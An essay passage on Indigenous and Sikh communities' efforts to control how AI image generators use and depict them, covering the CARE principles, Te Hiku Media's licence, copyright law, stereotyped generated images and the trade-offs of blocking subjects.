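### Indigenous data sovereignty and CARE

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern how others collect, own, access, interpret and use data about their communities and knowledge. This definition comes from an opinion article in the UN's magazine, the *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2026), and is not a UN statement. The article bases this right on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which affirms self-determination and the principle of free, prior and informed consent. Under that principle, work can begin only after the community understands what it involves and agrees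 to it without pressure.

The article calls for consent throughout the design, use, evaluation and revision of an AI system. A community that let a developer train one generator on its photographs could therefore refuse to let the developer use them for the next. The authors also want Indigenous people to sit on the bodies that set standards and audit systems, not just to be consulted. They argue that communities should share some knowledge only under their own rules, and that other knowledge should be "not digitized at all".

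The CARE principles turn the general claim into guidance for people who handle data. An international network of Indigenous data sovereignty groups drew them up after consulting Indigenous peoples, researchers, non-profit organisations and governments. They respond to an earlier set called FAIR, which asks researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* objects that FAIR encourages sharing while ignoring history and differences in power. The University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* summarises the four parts:

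- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should be able to benefit from the data.
- Authority to control: others must recognise Indigenous peoples' rights in the data and respect their authority over it.
- Responsibility: people who work with the data must share how it supports self-determination and collective benefit.
- Ethics: the rights and wellbeing of Indigenous peoples should be the main concern at every stage of the data's use.

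Suppose a museum puts 500 well-captioned photographs of a ceremony online under an open licence. This is good practice under the FAIR principles, and a developer can download the photographs and train a generator on them. Under the CARE principles, the museum and the developer should also have asked the people who hold the ceremony.

CARE covers data about a people, including pictures that outsiders made, so it covers more than copyright, which normally belongs to the person who took the photograph. But CARE is a set of principles and cannot compel a company to do anything. It was written for Indigenous peoples, so a religious community or a nationality that wanted the same authority would have to make its own case for it.

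Some communities exercise data sovereignty by choosing to join projects and having a say in the terms, rather than refusing. The United Nations article describes two examples. Members of First Nations in Canada are developing voice technology for Indigenous languages, and speakers of Taiwan's Formosan languages contribute to Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech.

### How an opt-out works

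To opt out of training, someone has to state their refusal in a form that developers can find and have some reason to obey. The available methods differ in who can use them and how much they cover.

| Instrument | Who can use it | What it does | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Whoever controls the data or tool | Sets conditions for everyone who uses it | Similar data from other sources |
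| Crawler signal | The operator of a website | Asks automated programs not to collect its pages | Copies on other sites, and programs that ignore the request |
| Contract | An organisation that supplies data | Limits what one developer may do | Every other developer |
| Legal reservation | The copyright holder | Withdraws permission to use the work | Pictures whose copyright belongs to someone else |

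Websites usually signal their wishes to crawlers through robots.txt, a short text file that lists the parts of the site particular programs should not visit. The file does not block programs that ignore it. It applies to web addresses rather than subjects, so a village can use it to ask crawlers to skip its own website, but not the photographs of the village in a visitor's travel blog.

The developer then has to match the refusal to items in its training data. This is fairly easy for a website, because the developer can skip every file from that address. It is much harder for a community, whose pictures may appear on thousands of sites with captions that never name it. Excluding the pictures from future training also doesn't change the current model, which keeps what it has learned unless the developer retrains it or finds a reliable way to remove a subject.

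### Te Hiku Media's licence

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in northern New Zealand, has the most developed licence of this kind, although it covers language, not pictures. The broadcaster has worked with the Māori language for over 30 years, according to its own article, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*. It has built several AI tools, including Rongo, an app that helps people with Māori pronunciation, and Papa Reo, a programming interface that lets other software detect speech.

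In its *Kaitiakitanga License*, named after a Māori word for guardianship, the broadcaster Te Hiku Media explains why it did not publish its tools for anyone to use. It argues that colonisation has held back Māori people's ability to innovate, and that "simply opening access" would let others colonise them again digitally. Larger companies could use the tools to build competing products, and Māori might end up buying back technology based on their own language.

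The licence comes in several versions. For Rongo, Te Hiku Media declares itself the guardian of all the data that users share. It may use recordings to improve its pronunciation and speech recognition models, but only for purposes that fit its values and support the Māori language. Kukutai (2024) reports that the terms for Papa Reo prohibit surveillance, tracking and building collections of Māori text or speech. The terms for another tool, Kaituhi, prohibit any attempt to use it to build Māori data sets or language models.

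A company that wanted Māori training data would have to ask Te Hiku Media for permission. Its *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* gives priority to requests from Indigenous communities and from organisations that help them revive their languages. The licence therefore allows some access, but an organisation accountable to Māori speakers decides who gets it, rather than the company that wants the data.

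A community could adapt this approach to a photographic archive by allowing schools to use the pictures but forbidding anyone to train an image generator on them. Te Hiku Media links to a guide for groups that want to write their own licence. The licence would bind only people who use the archive, not a company that has gathered similar pictures elsewhere. It would also be hard to enforce, because developers rarely disclose their training data and the community might never learn of a breach.

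### What the law gives to groups

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows companies to copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. Rights holders can make this reservation in machine-readable form for material online. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can include large image generators, to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

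Both laws let the rights holder decide. If a tourist photographs a Sami wedding in Finland, the tourist, not the couple, can normally withhold the picture. EU data protection law gives the couple some rights, as individuals, over recognisable pictures of themselves. None of these laws lets the Sami as a people withdraw every picture of a Sami wedding.

Australian law has a similar gap. Copyright ends 70 years after the creator's death, so, as Okely points out, it does not protect designs that are hundreds or thousands of years old. Creators also have moral rights, including the right to be named and the right to object to treatment of their work that damages their honour or reputation. These rights could help a living Aboriginal painter whose work a generator imitates, but they would do little for a language group whose markings have no single known author.

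In 2025 the Australian government was preparing a separate law on Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property, meaning Indigenous peoples' rights in their traditional knowledge and cultural material. It had set up a First Nations working group to advise on the next stages. Okely expected the law to protect against fake art and the misrepresentation of culture, and also welcomed a 2024 international treaty on traditional knowledge, which only Malawi had ratified at the time. That treaty deals with what patent applicants must disclose about genetic resources, so it would not help a community control pictures.

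### Pictures that remain after an opt-out

Even a perfectly enforced opt-out removes only the pictures that the community controls. Suppose a generator's training data contains 1,000 captioned pictures of a community, 300 by its members and 700 by visitors. If the members withdraw theirs, the visitors' share rises from 70% to 100%. Researchers found thresholds of a few hundred pictures for faces and painting styles, so the remaining 700 could easily be enough for recognisable images. The generator would still draw the community, but its images would reflect less of how members see themselves.

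The dispute over Adobe Stock shows how little control a community has over such pictures. In March 2025 Guenzler found many AI-generated images on the site labelled "Indigenous Australians". Some showed children who looked South-East Asian, and one showed a man in a Native American-style headband. The markings on people's faces and bodies had no meaning for any clan. Several descriptions used "Aborigine", an outdated term that many Aboriginal people find offensive.

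Adobe replied that its collection reflects the "creative vision of its contributors" and that, unless marked as editorial, the content "should not be interpreted as factual". That reasonably describes a marketplace for illustrations, but a customer who searches for Indigenous Australians is likely to take an image's label literally. Adobe did not explain how it trains its own models, and the reporting did not establish which generators had made the images. Withdrawing Aboriginal art from training would not have removed any of these images from sale. If they remain online, another developer could train a generator on them and their labels.

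Hannah McGlade, a Noongar woman and a senior Indigenous fellow at the UN's human rights office, called the use of AI-generated images as stock pictures "entirely inappropriate" and suggested a boycott. Other critics wanted Adobe to stop selling generated Indigenous images without consulting the communities and getting their consent, but this demand did not cover the data used for training.

A study at the University of Waikato in New Zealand suggests that a generator influenced by outsiders' old pictures of a people may depict them in the same way. In the study, Hellmann asked OpenAI's Sora for scenes from New Zealand's history between the 1700s and the 1860s, using short prompts to see what the model would add. It returned nearly identical images each time. "New Zealand in the 1700s" produced a golden forest valley with a few Māori as decoration, but none of the gardens and fortified villages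 they had built. The scene resembled colonial landscape paintings that made the country look unclaimed.

Sora produced a brown-tinted studio portrait of a dignified man in a cloak when given the prompt "a Māori in the 1860s". In that decade many Māori were resisting British attempts to confiscate their land. Hellmann argues that such images make colonisation look peaceful and so weaken present-day Māori claims for redress.

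The study shows what Sora draws by default, not all it could draw, since a user might have asked for a fortified village. OpenAI does not disclose Sora's training sources, so Hellmann infers from the style that Sora learned from colonial archives. This is plausible, and if it is right, present-day Māori could withhold every photograph they own without changing how Sora depicts them.

### A separate rule on images

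A community that wants no generated pictures of a subject needs a rule on what the generator produces. Developers already apply such rules to individuals. In October 2025, OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. on its Sora app after his estate complained. WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* reports that users had made fake videos of King stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police.

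OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but concluded that public figures and their families should have the final say, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). Storyboard18's *OpenAI pauses Sora’s use of Martin Luther King Jr.’s likeness amid backlash* reported that the company invited authorised representatives and estate owners to make similar requests.

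So a company can bar a subject on request, even when it accepts that some depictions would be legitimate. King's case was easier than a community's would be, because he was one recognisable man and a single legal body represented him. A community has many members, its boundaries may be unclear, and several organisations may claim to act for it.

### Sikh objections to images of the Gurus

The ten human Gurus of Sikhism lived between 1469 and 1708, before photography, so nobody can check a generated face against a real one. Many Sikhs also object to depicting the Gurus at all. *Sikhi and AI* (2026), a conference paper, treats forbidden depiction as a harm separate from factual error.

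Both kinds of objection came up in May 2025, when the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee posted a video with AI-generated animation of Guru Gobind Singh, the tenth Guru. ThePrint's *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee takes down video after backlash over AI depiction* quotes a professor, Amarjit Singh, who listed mistakes such as green war flags and companions wearing plumes that only a Guru would have worn. Correcting these mistakes would not have resolved the objection from Sukhbir Singh Badal, the leader of a Sikh political party, who said the Sikh code of conduct prohibits any visual representation of the Gurus. Rathee withdrew the video.

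Two months later, the Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC), an elected body that manages Sikh temples in northern India, complained directly to the developers. *SGPC Raises Objection To AI-Generated Misinformation On Sikhism* (Moudgil, 2025) reports that the committee emailed companies and services including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Midjourney on 31 July 2025. Its president said distorted depictions of the Gurus, especially altered images, had hurt Sikhs. The committee asked the companies to correct such content and stop spreading inaccurate information about Sikh scripture and history. It also appealed to India's home minister for a policy.

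As reported, the request was for accuracy, not for a block on all images of the Gurus. The Tribune's *SGPC writes to AI platforms, raises concern over 'wrong' information on Gurbani* also describes it in similar terms. Neither newspaper reported a reply, though both wrote on the day of the emails. Later coverage of the committee's work on AI does not mention a reply either.

In December 2025, clergy at the Akal Takht, the highest seat of Sikh authority on worldly matters, banned the use of AI, animation or film to portray the Gurus, their families, Sikh warriors and martyrs, and sacred Sikh ceremonies, according to Babushahi's *No AI films on Sikh Gurus, no beach or palace Anand Karaj* (2025). They told the SGPC to inform India's major film producers. Babushahi does not mention a similar message to AI companies, so it is unclear whether anyone has formally asked a developer to make its generator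 decline such requests.

If someone did, the developer would have to decide how far the rule extends. The prompts in this table are invented.

| Scope of the rule | A prompt it would stop | A problem it would cause |
|---|---|---|
| The Gurus' names | "Guru Nanak teaching beside a river" | Users could ask for "a Sikh saint with a halo" instead |
| Any picture that resembles a Guru | "A Sikh saint with a halo" | It might block a portrait of someone's white-bearded grandfather |
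| Everything in the 2025 directive | "A Sikh warrior in 1710" | A Sikh couple might be unable to illustrate a wedding invitation |

The first version would be easy to get around but would affect ordinary Sikhs very little. The second depends on a monitor distinguishing a holy man from an elderly man in a turban, and its mistakes would mainly affect Sikhs. The third would stop the generator from depicting much of Sikh history and worship, including in pictures that many Sikhs would be glad to have. A developer that wanted to respect the religious objection without erasing the community would have good reason to start with the first version, and perhaps extend it to pictures with a halo or other signs that the user wants a Guru.

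### Who speaks for a community

The Sikh case also shows how hard it can be to find out what a community wants. The SGPC's rules have changed several times. ThePrint recounts that the committee passed a resolution against actors playing the Gurus in 2003, allowed an animated film about the sons of Guru Gobind Singh in 2014, and extended its restriction to animation in 2019. In a later notice, the SGPC banned portrayals of the Gurus and their families in every kind of film "till further decision". A developer that based its filter on the committee's 2014 policy would have had to rewrite it in 2019.

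Some Sikhs have criticized the SGPC as too strict, and others as too lenient. Dharam Singh, who wrote an encyclopedia of Sikhism, told ThePrint that the SGPC had become too strict, arguing that the animated film had taught young people about their history, though he still supported the ban on actors. Malkit Singh, a critic quoted in Sikh Siyasat News' *Akal Takht Directive Prohibiting Films on Sikh Guru’s and Sikh Shaheed’s*, thought the 2025 directive was correct but late. He complained that the SGPC was still showing the same animated film in villages.

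Others want the companies to have more Sikh material, at least text. Harmeet Shah Singh of the charity UNITED SIKHS (UK) tested a Sikh-branded chatbot and found that it invented scripture, as NewsDrum's *As India prepares for AI summit, Sikhs take lead* reported in February 2026. In The Tribune's *Task before Sikh Panth*, he proposes verified texts that developers can use and clear limits on generated scripture. A community could reasonably supply its scripture so that a chatbot quotes it correctly, and still bar pictures of the Gurus.

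The SGPC has set up an expert panel to draft guidelines on AI, including its use in religious imagery, according to The Pioneer's *SGPC sets up panel to shield Sikhi from AI*. The panel's recommendations could give companies more precise guidance than a general complaint would. However, Sikhs in Britain or Canada cannot vote in SGPC elections. The SGPC also appoints the head of the Akal Takht, so the two bodies are not independent of each other. The Akal Takht takes part in disputes with politicians. The Wire reported that in June 2026, months before a state election, it declared Punjab's chief minister an opponent of the Sikh community.

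A defender of the SGPC could reply that every representative body has critics and political interests, including the parliaments whose laws companies obey. If developers waited for unanimity, no community could refuse anything. The committee is elected, its objection to human portrayal of the Gurus goes back decades, and even Dharam Singh accepts part of it. This reply is strong for pictures of the Gurus themselves but weaker for warriors and ceremonies, where the 2025 directive went further than the earlier rules and Sikhs have more to lose.

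Some communities have formal ways of deciding who may act for them. The *Terms of use* of Te Whata, a New Zealand data platform, provide for an Iwi Information Manager, who is authorised to act on the platform for a named iwi, or Māori tribe. Before accepting a request, a developer could similarly ask for a named body, evidence that members had chosen it, and a way for other members to object. This would suit a tribe with a register of members much better than a people like the Rohingya, many of whom live in refugee camps or scattered across several countries.

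### What a block would take away

If generators declined these requests, historians and journalists would lose some legitimate pictures. Hellmann warns that filters for biased images can also remove "uncomfortable truths, such as depictions of colonial violence". A rule against generated pictures of Māori in the 1860s would prevent the misleading studio portrait, but it would also stop a teacher from illustrating a battle over confiscated land. Hellmann has more hope for teaching people how these systems work, and gives the example of social media users who already generate history from a Māori point of view, which a block would also prevent.

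Supporters of a block can fairly say that journalists should not present generated images as records of events anyway, and would still have news photographs, archives and paintings. This argument is weaker for events that nobody photographed, and for community members who disagree with their leaders. A Sikh artist who thinks that pictures of the Gurus help children to learn could still paint one, but a company would be enforcing a religious ruling against her in a tool she pays for. Unlike the decision by King's family, which concerned one man, the clergy's ruling would apply to millions of people, some of whom reject it.

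If a developer published the list of blocked subjects, outsiders could learn from it that a secret ceremony existed and look for it elsewhere. Keeping the list private would only partly solve this, since users could work out the entries by seeing which prompts failed. It would also prevent members of the community from checking what someone had asked to block on their behalf. Wording the entries more broadly would reveal less, but the generator would then decline more requests.

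The risks are greater for a persecuted group. A leaked request could expose the names and addresses of its representatives. A hostile government could also claim to speak for a minority and ask companies to block images of it. Myanmar's government has long refused to recognise the Rohingya as one of the country's ethnic groups, so a developer that accepted requests from states could help make them invisible. The Rohingya workshop participant wanted more pictures of his people.

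Critics of opting out make the related argument that a community that withholds its pictures leaves generators to learn from caricatures. The examples of the 300 withdrawn photographs and Sora's portrait of a Māori man support them. If Aboriginal artists keep their work out of training and the fake images on Adobe Stock stay in, a later generator could learn more from those images than from real Aboriginal art.

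Communities can reply that the developer causes the caricature by choosing to train on outsiders' pictures and generate images from them, so the developer should remove the worst of those pictures or flag the result. On this view, it is unfair to tell people to give up their data to stop a company from misrepresenting them. Communities can also reply that refusing now may secure better terms later, as Te Hiku Media's licence is meant to do, and that they can meanwhile use their pictures in their own generators.

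Both replies are fair, but neither improves the picture that a teacher gets today. What the generator should do depends on whether the community has only withheld its data or has also asked not to be depicted. If it has only withheld data, the generator lacks information, and a notice that its pictures come mainly from outsiders would be accurate and useful. If the community has also asked not to be depicted, the generator should decline and name the body that made the request and the subject it covers. Saying only "we are not allowed", as another participant suggested, would give members who disagree with the rule nobody to contact.
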